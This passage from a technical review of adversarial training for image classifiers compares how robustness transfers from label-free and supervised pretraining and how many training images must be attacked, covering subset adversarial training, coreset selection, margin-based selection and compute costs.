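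Fan and colleagues did use AutoAttack when they tested transfer to STL-10, which has nearly the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. The table again lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Pretraining | CIFAR-10 → STL-10, clean head | CIFAR-100 → STL-10, clean head | CIFAR-10 → STL-10, full fine-tuning | CIFAR-100 → STL-10, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial | 54.70 / 22.26 | 51.11 / 19.54 | 62.78 / 33.10 | 55.85 / 29.18 |
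| RoCL | 54.56 / 18.65 | 47.86 / 12.39 | 61.75 / 29.40 | 57.83 / 27.55 |
| ACL | 55.81 / 25.29 | 45.91 / 21.75 | 62.65 / 32.50 | 57.16 / 28.68 |
| AdvCL | 63.73 / 25.74 | 50.71 / 20.86 | 63.52 / 34.70 | 61.56 / 30.51 |

With clean heads, ACL and AdvCL are 1.3 to 3.5 points more robust than supervised pretraining. On CIFAR-10's own labels, ACL was three points less robust, so label-free pretraining seems to compare better with supervised pretraining when the dataset changes. When pretrained on CIFAR-10, AdvCL has higher clean accuracy than the supervised backbone, and about the same share of its correct answers stay correct under attack (40%, compared with 41% for the supervised backbone). ACL's clean accuracy is close to the supervised backbone's, but 45% of its correct answers stay correct.

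Gowal and colleagues found a much larger difference when they compared BYORL with adversarial training that used CIFAR-10's labels. They trained the new heads on attacked images. On CIFAR-100, the BYORL backbone reached 28.24% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, compared with 14.43% for the supervised backbone. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, the BYORL backbone reached 14.82% and the supervised one 7.21%. This is likely because a backbone trained to separate CIFAR-10's ten classes can discard details that don't help with that task but are needed to tell CIFAR-100's classes apart.

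BYORL's advantage over the supervised backbone was less consistent on STL-10, where CIFAR-10's labels are more relevant. BYORL was 4.7 points ahead under the L2 attack, but the two were nearly equal under L∞. With only 1% of the STL-10 labels, the supervised backbone was ahead under L2, by 37.71% to 33.85%.

BYORL's heads did almost as well without adversarial training. Under the L2 attack, training the head on clean images instead of attacked ones lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 points on STL-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100. Under L∞, it lowered robust accuracy by 1.3 points on STL-10 and 2.6 on CIFAR-100, where the clean-trained head reached 12.21%. Shafahi's supervised backbone reached 11.63% on the same transfer, but under a weaker attack. BYORL also had a bigger network than the ResNet-18 in the tables, and 500,000 extra unlabelled images.

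### ImageNet and masked images

Extra unlabelled images let Gowal's group work with very few labels. At an L2 budget of 0.5, a head trained on 500 labelled CIFAR-10 images reached 75.50% robust accuracy, about two points below the 77.61% reached with all 50,000. Without the extra images, 500 labels gave 65.43%.

They also trained BYORL on ImageNet. With a linear head trained on clean images, it had 65.27% clean accuracy and 43.83% robust accuracy at 4/255. With 1% of the labels, robust accuracy was 31.99%. They cite 39.7% for ordinary adversarial training, measured with a weaker attack, and 47.00% for the best published method at the time. The networks weren't matched, since BYORL used a ResNet-50 with four times the usual width, trained for 300 epochs on 128 specialised processor cores. The experiment shows that label-free robust pretraining can work on ImageNet, but not that it takes less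 compute than supervised adversarial training or is a better choice.

Later work, including *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization* (2023), refined contrastive methods. Vision transformers also allow another approach, because they process an image as a grid of patches. A trainer can hide some patches and have the network reconstruct them. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) adapted this for adversarial pretraining in *MIMIR*.

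MIMIR hides 75% of the patches at random and perturbs the visible ones to make the reconstruction as inaccurate as possible. The encoder processes only the visible, attacked patches, and a small decoder then tries to reproduce the original, unattacked image. To succeed, the encoder has to keep information about the picture and discard the perturbation. The loss is

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,\,x_{\text{re}})+\lambda\,I(x+\delta;\,z)$$

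where x_re is the reconstruction and MSE is its mean squared error. I is mutual information, which measures how much the features z reveal about the attacked input x + δ. Penalising it discourages the encoder from passing on details that the reconstruction doesn't need, which should include the perturbation.

Hiding most of the image also reduces the computation needed for each attack step. If a transformer divides an image into 196 patches and 147 are hidden, the encoder processes only the remaining 49.

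Xu et al. tested MIMIR on CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, using standard vision transformers, Swin transformers and the convolutional network ConvNeXt. They report that it outperformed the best existing adversarial training on ImageNet under RobustBench's standard evaluation. But after pretraining, they added a classification layer and fine-tuned the model with labels, so the result is comparable to the full fine-tuning test above. The result supports masked-image pretraining as a starting point for a robust ImageNet classifier, but doesn't measure how much robustness a frozen backbone would pass on to another dataset.

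The benefit probably depends on using adversarial attacks during pretraining. Xu and colleagues point to earlier work in which ordinary masked-image pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K produced robust classifiers no better than those trained from scratch. In some set-ups, starting from CLIP made the classifiers worse.

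## Can part of the training set go unattacked without losing robustness on the same task?

A network loses little robustness on the same task when only half of its training images are attacked. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Losch and colleagues, a network trained this way had 66.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 69.0% for one trained with attacks on every image. Attacking only a tenth of the images gave 52.1%. In these experiments, choosing the images at random worked about as well as choosing the hardest ones.

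Other papers report that choosing carefully which images to attack matters a lot, or that attacking only some images can work better than attacking all of them. These claims mostly rest on comparisons with poorly trained networks.

### Subset adversarial training

Losch's group calls its method subset adversarial training (SAT). Before training starts, the researchers split the training set into two parts, A and B. They train one network on all the images but make adversarial examples only for those in A:

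$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[w_A\,\mathbf{1}_A(x)\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\;+\;w_B\,\mathbf{1}_B(x)\,L(\theta,\,x,\,y)\Big]$$

The indicator 1_A(x) is 1 if image x is in A and 0 otherwise, and 1_B(x) is defined the same way for B. Images in A therefore contribute the usual adversarial loss, and images in B contribute the standard training loss. The weights w_A and w_B are both 1 in the experiments below, though changing them helps when transferring the backbone to a new task.

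B stays the same throughout training, so the network never sees a perturbed version of any image in it. Most other ways of attacking fewer images don't guarantee this. For example, a trainer that attacks a random half of each batch will have attacked each image about 100 times after 200 epochs. This saves as much computation as SAT with half the images in A, but a good result wouldn't show that robustness learned on some images extends to others. SAT can show this, because any robustness on images like those in B must come from attacks on the images in A.

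### Attacking a single class

In the clearest test of this, Losch and colleagues put one CIFAR-10 class in A and the other nine in B, then trained a ResNet-18 using PGD-7. They repeated this for each of the ten classes.

They also ranked the classes by difficulty. For this they trained an ordinary classifier without attacks and recorded how unsure it was about each training image, measured by the entropy of its predictions:

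$$H(x)=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{e=1}^{M}\sum_{i}p_{e,i}(x)\,\log p_{e,i}(x)$$

Here p_{e,i}(x) is the probability the classifier gives class i after epoch e, and M is the number of epochs. The entropy for an epoch is 0.06 if the classifier gives one class 99% and another 1%, and 0.69 if it gives each of them 50%. Because the entropy is averaged over epochs, an image the classifier learned late counts as harder than one it learned early, even if it ends up equally sure of both. The difficulty of a class is the average difficulty of its images.

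The table lists the classes from hardest to easiest. It gives robust accuracy (%) at three L2 budgets on the nine classes that the trainer never attacked.

| Attacked class | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 58.0 | 37.8 | 12.0 |
| Dog | 35.6 | 34.9 | 14.1 |
| Bird | 55.6 | 34.3 | 9.1 |
| Deer | 59.0 | 34.2 | 8.4 |
| Plane | 27.7 | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Frog | 39.5 | 28.4 | 6.9 |
| Horse | 33.1 | 27.3 | 5.4 |
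| Ship | 30.6 | 24.5 | 5.6 |
| Truck | 29.3 | 21.9 | 7.0 |
| Car | 27.6 | 17.1 | 3.1 |

At the usual attack budget of 0.5, a network with standard training has almost 0% accuracy under attack on every class. Attacking only one class during training, whichever it is, makes the other nine somewhat robust. Attacking cats gives them more than twice as much robustness as attacking cars, but still only about half as much as attacking every class, which gives them about 72% accuracy. At a budget of 1.0, little of the protection is left.

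Attacking harder classes during training generally protects the other classes better, although the best class to attack changes with the budget. This held even when Losch and colleagues counted only the images that each network classified correctly before the attack, so differences in clean accuracy don't explain the pattern.

Attacking one class during training does not always protect similar classes the most. Attacking only cars gave 35% robust accuracy on trucks, while attacking only cats gave 53% and attacking only birds gave 56%. One possible reason is that the network learns to predict "car" when a vehicle looks perturbed, since cars were the only perturbed images in its training. An attack could then easily make it classify a truck as a car. This would also fit the results for cars, which were more robust when the trainer attacked only cars (94%) than when it attacked every class (85%).

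The attacked images can also come from outside the original task. In another test, the researchers added an eleventh class to CIFAR-10, consisting of 2,500 rodent images from CIFAR-100, and attacked only that class. Robust accuracy on the ten original classes was 33.3%, although the attacked images made up less than 5% of the training set.

When A contained several classes, choosing the hardest first gave better results on CIFAR-10 than choosing at random, until A contained eight of the ten classes. The advantage largely disappeared on datasets with more classes.

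### Attacking the hardest images

A can also contain individual images from every class, which gives much more robustness for the same number of attacks. Attacking all 5,000 cat images gave 39.0% robust accuracy over the whole CIFAR-10 test set, whereas attacking the 5,000 images with the highest entropy gave 52.1%. The table shows how accuracy changed as Losch and colleagues added more images to A, starting with the hardest.

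| Images attacked (of 50,000) | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 52.1 | 91.9 |
| 10,000 | 59.1 | 91.2 |
| 15,000 | 63.3 | 90.5 |
| 20,000 | 64.9 | 89.7 |
| 25,000 | 66.3 | 89.4 |
| 35,000 | 67.7 | 89.2 |
| 50,000 | 69.0 | 89.2 |

Attacking a tenth of the images gives three-quarters of the robust accuracy of attacking them all, and attacking half gives 96%. The 2.7 points lost by attacking only half are probably a real loss, since sampling error on the 9,000 test images is only about half a point. According to the abstract, half of the data recovers "most of" the robustness, "even on ImageNet". The first claim seems right, but the dataset was a 200-class subset of ImageNet that leaves out classes that closely resemble each other, such as similar breeds of dog.

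The comparison with full adversarial training is fair. Adversarial training often overfits, so robust accuracy on new images falls if training goes on too long. Losch and colleagues therefore kept the best version of every network, including the one trained on attacks against all images. They chose each version using a tenth of the test images and measured final accuracy on the rest.

When only a few training images are attacked, clean accuracy is up to 2.7 points higher than with full adversarial training. Using TRADES gives up some clean accuracy for more robustness. It raised robust accuracy from 52.1% to 57.2% with 5,000 attacked images and from 64.9% to 66.1% with 20,000, but lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 5 points, to below that of full adversarial training.

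### Why does random choice do about as well?

Attacking the easiest images first gave much lower robust accuracy than attacking the hardest first. But attacking randomly chosen images worked about as well as attacking the hardest, even when only 5,000 were attacked. Two other measures of difficulty gave similar results to entropy, so the choice of measure probably doesn't explain why the hardest images had little advantage over random ones.

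Losch and colleagues suggest that variety among the attacked images matters more than difficulty. Researchers often assume that hard images are the most useful to attack because they lie near the boundary between classes, but if that were the main factor, the hardest images should work better than a random mix. The easiest images of a class tend to resemble each other, and the network already classifies them by a wide margin, so it learns little from attacks on them. A random subset includes both hard and typical images from every class.

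The comparison between 5,000 cat images and 5,000 hard images from all classes supports this explanation, but it remains a conjecture because no experiment varied diversity while keeping difficulty the same.

The best choice of images to attack also depends on whether the rest are kept for standard training. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (Ramesh, Roy and colleagues, 2025) discards them. It keeps the easy images, those on which the network's loss is least sensitive to pixel changes. With TRADES training, this improved robust accuracy by up to 5% over other subset-selection methods. The result is compatible with the SAT results, because in SAT the network still learns what each class looks like from the unattacked images, so A can concentrate on difficult cases. When the other images are discarded, the network also has to learn the classes from the chosen ones.

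Attacking only the hardest images can also fail completely. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, attacking the hardest tenth of the data gave 0% robust accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Losch and colleagues compare this to "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network resists the perturbations that the training attack finds but has no defence against a stronger attack. They had already increased the number of PGD steps from seven to ten and reduced the step size to 1/255, which lessened the problem but did not eliminate it.

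The failure didn't occur with a random tenth or with the easiest tenth. Random choice is therefore safer when A is small, and it needs no ranking.

### Choosing new images during training

Several methods choose the images to attack again and again as the network changes. The best developed of them uses coresets, which are small weighted subsets that stand in for a whole dataset. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2021), in *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond*, look for a subset S that would update the network in almost the same way as all the images together:

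$$\min_{S,\,\gamma}\ \Big\|\sum_{i}\nabla_\theta L_i-\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j\nabla_\theta L_j\Big\|$$

L_i is the loss on the attacked version of image i, and γ_j is the weight given to chosen image j. For example, if three images had nearly the same gradient, the subset S could contain just one of them with a weight of 3. Finding the best subset exactly is intractable, so the researchers used two existing approximate methods, CRAIG and GradMatch.

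Training begins with attacks on the whole dataset. Then, every few epochs, the trainer attacks every image, computes approximate gradients from the last layer and chooses a new coreset. Until the next selection, it trains only on attacked versions of the chosen images. Every image is therefore attacked at some point, so the method can't show whether some could have gone unattacked from the start.

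On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget, a ResNet-18 trained with a CRAIG coreset of half the images reached 45.07% robust accuracy in 148 minutes. Full adversarial training reached 41.39% in 293 minutes. Clean accuracy was 2.8 points lower with the coreset.

Training for too long is a likelier reason for the fully trained network's lower robustness than its use of all the data. In *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, a longer version of the work, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022) also trained a larger network for half as many epochs. The table gives its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the training time.

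| Length of training | All images | Half the images, chosen by CRAIG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.49%, 2,713 minutes | 41.78%, 1,365 minutes |
| Half as many epochs | 48.86%, 1,024 minutes | 48.90%, 517 minutes |

Shorter training on all the images took less time and produced a more robust model than the original training on a coreset. A time-saving method therefore has to do better than simply stopping earlier. The coreset did so when it was also trained on the shorter schedule, matching the robustness of full training in half the time, though its clean accuracy was 3.6 points lower.

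Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested a close relative of SAT, using the unchosen half of the data for standard training instead of ignoring it. With the ResNet-18 and CRAIG, this raised clean accuracy from 80.36% to 84.43% but lowered robust accuracy from 45.07% to 39.83%. The lower figure is still 96% of the 41.39% from full adversarial training, the same share that Losch's group kept with half the images. The agreement is encouraging because the two experiments used different norms and different ways of choosing images, though the overtrained baseline probably makes the coreset version look better by comparison.

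They found that coresets beat random subsets of every size they tried, which seems to conflict with Losch's result. But they used TRADES for this comparison and discarded the images outside each subset, and a poorly chosen subset matters more when the network never sees the rest of the data.

Gupta and Narayan (2023), in *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?*, choose images with a test that takes much less computation. They add random noise of up to 60 on the 0–255 scale, or draw a few random grid lines across the image, and check whether the network's prediction changes. They attack only the images whose prediction changes, usually 30–40% of the dataset, and repeat the test every four epochs. Every third training step uses attacked images from this subset, and the other steps use ordinary images from the whole dataset.

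On CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 4/255, Gupta and Narayan's method reached 85.46% robust accuracy in 25.1 hours, compared with 86.10% in 49.7 hours when every training example was attacked. These figures are weak evidence of robustness to strong attacks, because Gupta and Narayan report no results under a multi-step attack. They trained with single-step FGSM, which can leave a network with no robustness to PGD, as in Wong's experiments.

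### Does choosing by margin beat choosing at random?

The strongest apparent evidence against random choice comes from Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*. In each batch, they favour images with a small margin, which is the difference between the logit of the correct class and the highest logit among the other classes. The chance of choosing an image is proportional to

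$$\frac{1}{|\text{margin}(x)|+\text{a small constant}}$$

The method attacks borderline images more often than the hardest ones. Three images with margins of 0.1, 1 and 5 have weights of about 10, 1 and 0.2, so a single draw picks the first one 89% of the time. The formula ignores the sign of the margin, so an image that the network gets badly wrong is as unlikely to be attacked as one it gets confidently right.

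Ye and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, attacking a quarter of each batch with PGD-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, and tested them with PGD-40.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-40 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 89.27 | 11.55 |
| Random quarter of each batch | 71.28 | 30.23 |
| Quarter chosen by margin | 79.32 | 40.25 |
| All images | 78.73 | 38.02 |

There are several reasons to doubt these numbers. If they are reliable, choosing examples by margin instead of at random adds ten points, and attacking the other three-quarters of the batch as well reduces robustness.

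The baseline is low, since a ResNet-18 with supervised adversarial training reached 42.22% at the same budget in Fan's experiments, even under the stronger AutoAttack. Ye and colleagues list AutoAttack as one of their tests but give no results for it. Their network trained without attacks also scored 11.55%, while other standard networks have scored 0.00% at this budget. This suggests that their PGD-40 attack was weaker than expected for 40 steps.

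The network trained with attacks on randomly chosen images had clean accuracy 7.5 points lower than the network trained with attacks on every image. Attacking fewer images should raise clean accuracy, as it did in Losch's experiments, so something other than a poor choice of images may have held this network back. Its lower clean accuracy also reduces the number of images it can classify correctly under attack.

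The difference in norm doesn't explain the disagreement. Losch's group repeated its experiments with the same L∞ budget of 8/255, and attacking randomly chosen images again worked about as well as attacking the hardest ones. With the smallest subsets, random choice worked far better, because training that attacked only the hardest tenth failed completely.

The two papers also differ in when they choose which images to attack. Losch and colleagues choose A once, using the predictions of a network trained without attacks. Ye and colleagues choose again in every batch, using the current network, so they can select the images that are borderline at that point in training. This could well work better than choosing in advance. Ye and colleagues' random choice also changes with each batch and eventually reaches almost every image, unlike Losch and colleagues' fixed random subset.

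Their loss also differs. They average the adversarial loss over only the attacked quarter of the batch, then add a separately weighted clean loss averaged over the whole batch. Each attacked image therefore has four times as much weight in the adversarial average as a clean image has in the clean average. In SAT with both weights at 1, every image counts equally.

### An independent rerun

In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison between random and margin-based selection. They trained each network three times with PGD-10 at 8/255 and tested it with PGD-50. The table gives average robust accuracy in per cent. The last column is for their own method, AGAT, which attacks the images whose logits change most, relative to the change in pixels, when the images are flipped, shifted or partly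 erased.

| Dataset and share attacked | Random | Margin | All images | AGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 31.95 | 31.92 | 36.09 | 38.49 |
| CIFAR-10, 30% | 31.00 | 31.46 | 36.09 | 37.85 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 10.22 | 12.83 | 14.21 | 18.27 |
| CIFAR-100, 30% | 8.73 | 13.37 | 14.21 | 18.74 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20% | 8.79 | 5.85 | 8.81 | 12.90 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 30% | 7.83 | 6.05 | 8.81 | 13.70 |

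The ten-point advantage of using margins to choose which images to attack disappeared on CIFAR-10. Margins helped on CIFAR-100 but did worse than random choice on Tiny-ImageNet, so these results are poor support for a general rule. On CIFAR-10, attacking a random 20% of the images kept 89% of the robust accuracy of full adversarial training, close to the 86% that Losch's group kept by attacking the hardest fifth.

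The rerun also has weaknesses. On all three datasets, attacking a random 30% of the training images gave lower robust accuracy than attacking a random 20%, which is hard to explain if the networks were well trained. Full adversarial training reached only 73.87% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so AGAT's lead over it may be due more to a weak baseline than to the method. The rerun did not reproduce the main conflict with Losch's findings, but a convincing test would need well-trained networks, AutoAttack and the same loss for every way of choosing images.

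Asante and colleagues reasonably object that an image can have a large margin and still lie near a point where the network's output changes sharply, so measuring the network only at the original image can miss the danger. Their proof shows that such networks exist, but not how common the problem is. Their alternative score has a similar limitation. Flipping or shifting an image changes its pixels far more than an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can, so the score may measure instability well outside the region the attacker can reach.

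### How much computation does it save?

If an ordinary weight update counts as one unit, training with k attack steps on every image costs about 1 + k units per image. If the trainer attacks only a share p of the images, the average falls to 1 + kp, and the cost relative to full adversarial training is

$$\frac{1+kp}{1+k}$$

With PGD-7, attacking half the images takes 4.5 units of compute, or 56% of the 8 units needed when every image is attacked. Attacking 30% of the images takes 39% of the full compute, and attacking 10% takes 21%. Compute can't fall below 12.5% because the network still has to train on every image.

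The CIFAR-10 training times from Shafahi's group roughly agree with the formula. Attacking half the images should take about the average of their times for standard training and full PGD-7 training, which is 57% of the full PGD-7 time.

Ranking the images takes extra training time because Losch's entropy scores require a complete run of standard training first. If that run takes as many epochs as the main one, it adds 12.5 percentage points, so attacking the hardest half takes about 69% of the time of full adversarial training instead of 56%. In the same total time, a trainer could skip the ranking and attack a random 64% of the images. Random choice does about as well, so the ranking is hard to justify as a way of saving time, though someone who already has a standard classifier for the dataset could reuse it to rank the images.

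Methods that choose which images to attack again in each batch need less computation at the start, but they may save less than expected. Ye and colleagues attack a quarter of each batch with ten steps, and they train on the attacked copies as well as the whole clean batch. By the same reasoning, this should take 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.75 units instead of 11, or about 34% of the computation for full training. They measured 198.53 minutes against 255.62 for full training, or 78% of the time. They describe this as a reduction of nearly two times, but the saving is 22%. Part of the gap between 34% and 78% may come from work that doesn't shrink with the number of attacked images, such as loading data, and from graphics processors being less efficient on small groups of images.

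In Asante's rerun, choosing which images to attack by their margins was slower than attacking all of them. On CIFAR-10 it took about 100 minutes, compared with 18.7 for full adversarial training. Calculating a margin needs only the network's ordinary output, so the code was probably inefficient. AGAT attacked only a fifth of the images, but it still took 16.1 minutes on CIFAR-10, a saving of 14%. On the other two datasets it saved about half the time.

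Reducing the number of attack steps can save more than leaving half the images unattacked. A single-step attack on every image takes 2 units, less than half the 4.5 units for PGD-7 on half the images. Attacking only half the images saves proportionally less when the attack has one step, because the formula then gives 75% of the units needed to attack them all. Coresets can save more, since they drop the unchosen images altogether. When Dolatabadi and colleagues combined a 50% coreset with a stable version of Wong's single-step method, training time on CIFAR-10 fell from 31.1 to 16.7 minutes. Robust accuracy stayed about the same (47.54% with all the images and 47.77% with the coreset), while clean accuracy fell from 86.20% to 82.56%.

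## How much of the pretraining set must be attacked for robustness to transfer?

Attacking about 30% of the source images gives a frozen backbone nearly as much transferable robustness as attacking all of them, if the attacked images carry extra weight in training. Losch and colleagues found this on CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The closest results on the full ImageNet come from a different method, which attacks every image early on and then drops most of them. It kept about 90% of the robustness while training mainly on a fifth of the images.

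### The transfer experiments

Losch and colleagues pretrained each backbone with subset adversarial training, attacking only the images in a fixed set A and training normally on the rest, B. They then froze the backbone, replaced its last layer with a head containing one hidden layer, and trained the head on the target task. They transferred a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-200, a subset of ImageNet, to Caltech-256 and Flowers-102. In the main experiments, they used an L2 attack budget of 0.5 for the small images and 3 for the large ones, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

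The hidden layer is as wide as the backbone's output, so these heads are fairly large. The CIFAR-10 head has about 267,000 weights, and the Flowers-102 head has 4.4 million but was trained on only 1,020 images. Larger heads can make a weak attack fail, as in Shafahi's experiments, but AutoAttack should avoid that problem.

It isn't clear whether Losch and colleagues trained the heads on adversarial examples. They describe the targets as tasks without explicit adversarial training, which suggests that they used clean images. But their appendix lists PGD training budgets for SVHN, Caltech-256 and Flowers-102, which they used only as targets. According to the README of their code repository, every experiment has a configuration file, so the files for the transfer runs should show how the heads were trained.

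Whether the heads trained on attacked images affects the size of the robust accuracies more than the comparison between backbones. If they did, some of the robustness came from training on the target task, which could hide some of the difference between a backbone trained with few attacks and one trained with many. That training couldn't account for all the robustness, since Hua's group found almost none when they trained heads on attacked images with a standard backbone.

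### Giving the attacked images more weight

In their source-task experiments, Losch and colleagues weighted every image equally in the loss. Robustness transferred poorly with this weighting, so they tried two others. The first balances the attacked set A and the unattacked set B by giving each image in A a weight of |B|/|A|. The second multiplies that weight by a factor that rises from 2, when A contains 10% of the images, to 10, when it contains 90%.

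Unattacked images always have a weight of 1. If 10 of 100 images are in A and the other 90 are in B, equal weights give A a total weight of 10 and B a total of 90, a ratio of 1 to 9. Balancing gives each attacked image a weight of 9, so both sets total 90. Doubling that weight to 18 gives A a total of 180, twice that of B. The table gives the ratio of A to B for each method, with the weight of a single attacked image in brackets.

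| Share of images attacked | Equal weights | Balanced sets | Extra weight on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 (1) | 1 to 1 (9) | 2 to 1 (18) |
| 90% | 9 to 1 (1) | 1 to 1 (0.11) | 10 to 1 (1.11) |

With ten of CIFAR-100's 100 classes in A, balancing the sets raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 8% to 30%. Balancing works badly when A is large, because each attacked image then counts only a ninth as much as an unattacked one. (The paper once attributes this problem to a small A, but its formula and an earlier passage indicate a small B.) Robustness transferred best with extra weight on A, which Losch and colleagues used in all their later transfer experiments.

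In the formula as written, these weights also make the whole loss larger. With 10% of the images attacked, the average weight is 2.7, compared with 1 in full adversarial training. Unless the code rescales the loss, this acts much like a higher learning rate, which could help or harm the backbone regardless of which images the trainer attacks. Dividing the weights by their average would remove the difference.

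### Why robustness on B falls while transfer improves

Putting extra weight on A raised robust accuracy on the attacked CIFAR-100 classes and lowered both clean and robust accuracy on the unattacked ones. Yet it improved robustness on CIFAR-10, whose classes were also not attacked during pretraining. Losch and colleagues note this contrast but don't explain it.

The likely reason is that the two tests use different heads. Robust accuracy on B depends on the source network's own last layer, which learned B's classes from a loss that now has little weight. Suppose an attack hardly changes the features of a rabbit picture in B, but the last layer misclassifies rabbits as a class in A even without an attack. The picture then counts as a failure, although its features are robust. For the target task, the researchers discard this layer and train a new head, giving every target class its full weight.

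Putting less weight on clean images should also improve the features, because the clean loss rewards fragile ones. When clean images carry nine-tenths of the weight, the loss strongly favors a network that keeps using fragile features, and a new head will use them too.

A simple test would be to freeze the backbone and train a new last layer on clean images of B's classes. If robust accuracy on B recovered, the old last layer would be the main cause of the drop. Shafahi's split of CIFAR-100 was a similar test, but that backbone had never trained on the new classes.

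### About 30% is nearly enough

With the extra weight on A, attacking 15,000 CIFAR-100 images brought robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 close to the level reached by attacking all 50,000. On ImageNet-200, attacking about 70,000 images did the same for Caltech-256 and Flowers-102. For CIFAR-10 and Flowers-102, attacking more images than that gave slightly better results than full adversarial training. The pattern was similar at an L∞ budget of 8/255, though robust accuracy was much lower for all three targets.

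Which images were attacked mattered about as much as it did on the source task. Attacking the hardest images first transferred more robustness than attacking the easiest first. Choosing images at random was competitive with both, and on Flowers-102 it was consistently better than choosing by difficulty. So ranking the images by difficulty isn't worth the extra training time for transfer either.

On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, attacking 5,000 images, a tenth of CIFAR-100, matched full adversarial training. But even the fully trained backbone reached only about 20% robust accuracy. Attacking 15,000 images raised this to about 22%. Losch and colleagues call this a substantial improvement, though it is only about two points.

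Building the attacked set A from whole classes takes more attacks to reach the same robustness than drawing images from every class. This is further evidence that variety matters, because a tenth of the images drawn from every class covers many more kinds of object than a tenth of the classes does. Choosing the hardest classes first helped only when A was small. With a larger A, it was no better than choosing classes at random.

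Single-step attacks worked nearly as well as PGD-7. Losch and colleagues used Wong's FGSM with a random start and again needed to attack about 30% of the images. Robust accuracy was slightly lower, especially when A was small, and clean accuracy was slightly higher. The two attacks gave similar results, with CIFAR-10 the main exception. If an ordinary weight update counts as one unit of computation, training with attacks on 30% of the images takes 1.3 units per image with a single step and 3.1 with PGD-7.

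Clean accuracy on the target task rose along with robust accuracy as A grew, whereas clean accuracy on the source task had fallen. Losch and colleagues connect this rise with Salman's finding that robust backbones give better clean accuracy on new tasks. The weighting could also explain it. When A is small and heavily weighted, the backbone learns mostly from a few thousand images, and a larger A gives it more varied images to learn from. Training with the same subset sizes and weights but no attacks would show how much of the rise is due to robustness.

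### Does it "recover" full robustness?

Losch and colleagues state the result in different ways. In the abstract, they write that attacking 30% of the data "can recover baseline robustness on the target task". In the results section, they write that it comes "near" the baseline, and in the conclusion they report "90% of the full robustness using 30% of data". In the abstract of his thesis, *Improving Trustworthiness of Deep Learning via Inspectable and Robust Representations* (2024), Losch writes that a small fraction of the data already gives "comparable robustness".

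The difference isn't trivial. If full adversarial training gave 45% robust accuracy on a target task, 90% of that would be 40.5%, and few engineers would call a 4.5-point loss a recovery. The 90% figure may come from the source task, where attacking 30% of CIFAR-10 kept 92% of the full robust accuracy. The paper gives most of its transfer results only as graphs, without exact numbers, so "about 90% or better" is the safest reading. That is still a good result for 39% of the computation.

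The small gains over full adversarial training are less certain. Flowers-102 had 1,020 test images, so a robust accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about three points either way. For CIFAR-10, the researchers also compared the three weighting methods by their robust accuracy on that same dataset, while full adversarial training had no weights to tune. But the 30% result held up on ImageNet-200, where they used the same weights.

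### What the experiments leave out

No run trains on A alone, so nobody knows what the unattacked images in B contribute. If A alone transferred equally well, a smaller adversarial pretraining set would be enough and the time spent on B would be wasted. With PGD-7 on 30% of the images, that time is 0.7 of the 3.1 units, or 23%. If A alone transferred worse, the clean images would be improving the features. The results with different weights hint that B may not help much, since moving weight from B to A improved transfer, and training on A alone is the same as giving B zero weight. But a little weight on B could still be better than none, particularly when A holds only 5,000 images.

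Losch and colleagues tested only frozen backbones. They cite earlier work in which frozen-backbone results reliably predicted results from fine-tuning the whole network, but that evidence is about clean accuracy. Full fine-tuning on clean images can erase a backbone's robustness even when all of its pretraining images were attacked, so a backbone pretrained with fewer attacked images would probably do no better. Full fine-tuning on attacked images is the more useful test. It can make up for a weak backbone, so attacking 30% of the pretraining set might be more than necessary.

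The source datasets were also small. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 images and ImageNet-200 about 260,000, while the pretraining sets that make adversarial training impractical have many millions. At that scale, it matters whether the trainer must attack a fixed share of the images or a fixed number. If 15,000 attacked images were always enough, the extra compute would be negligible on a large dataset. The two experiments suggest that the share is what matters, because ImageNet-200 needed almost five times as many attacked images as CIFAR-100. However, they also differed in resolution, architecture, budget and target tasks. Repeating the experiment on subsets of a single large dataset, with everything else held constant, would help show whether the share or the number matters.

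### Dropping the other images

In *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained mainly on a chosen subset of the data and dropped the rest. They wanted to speed up ACL, the label-free method from Jiang's group. They estimated that ACL would take 650 hours on ImageNet with four graphics processors, even with the images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.

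Without labels, they couldn't choose images by how well the network classifies them. They measured how far an attack can move an image's features instead, and called this distance the representational divergence (RD). It is the same idea as the sensitivity score in Nern's bound, except that it uses the projector's output and, usually, the KL divergence. Their method, robustness-aware coreset selection (RCS), looks for the subset S that would reduce this divergence most if the network took one training step on it:

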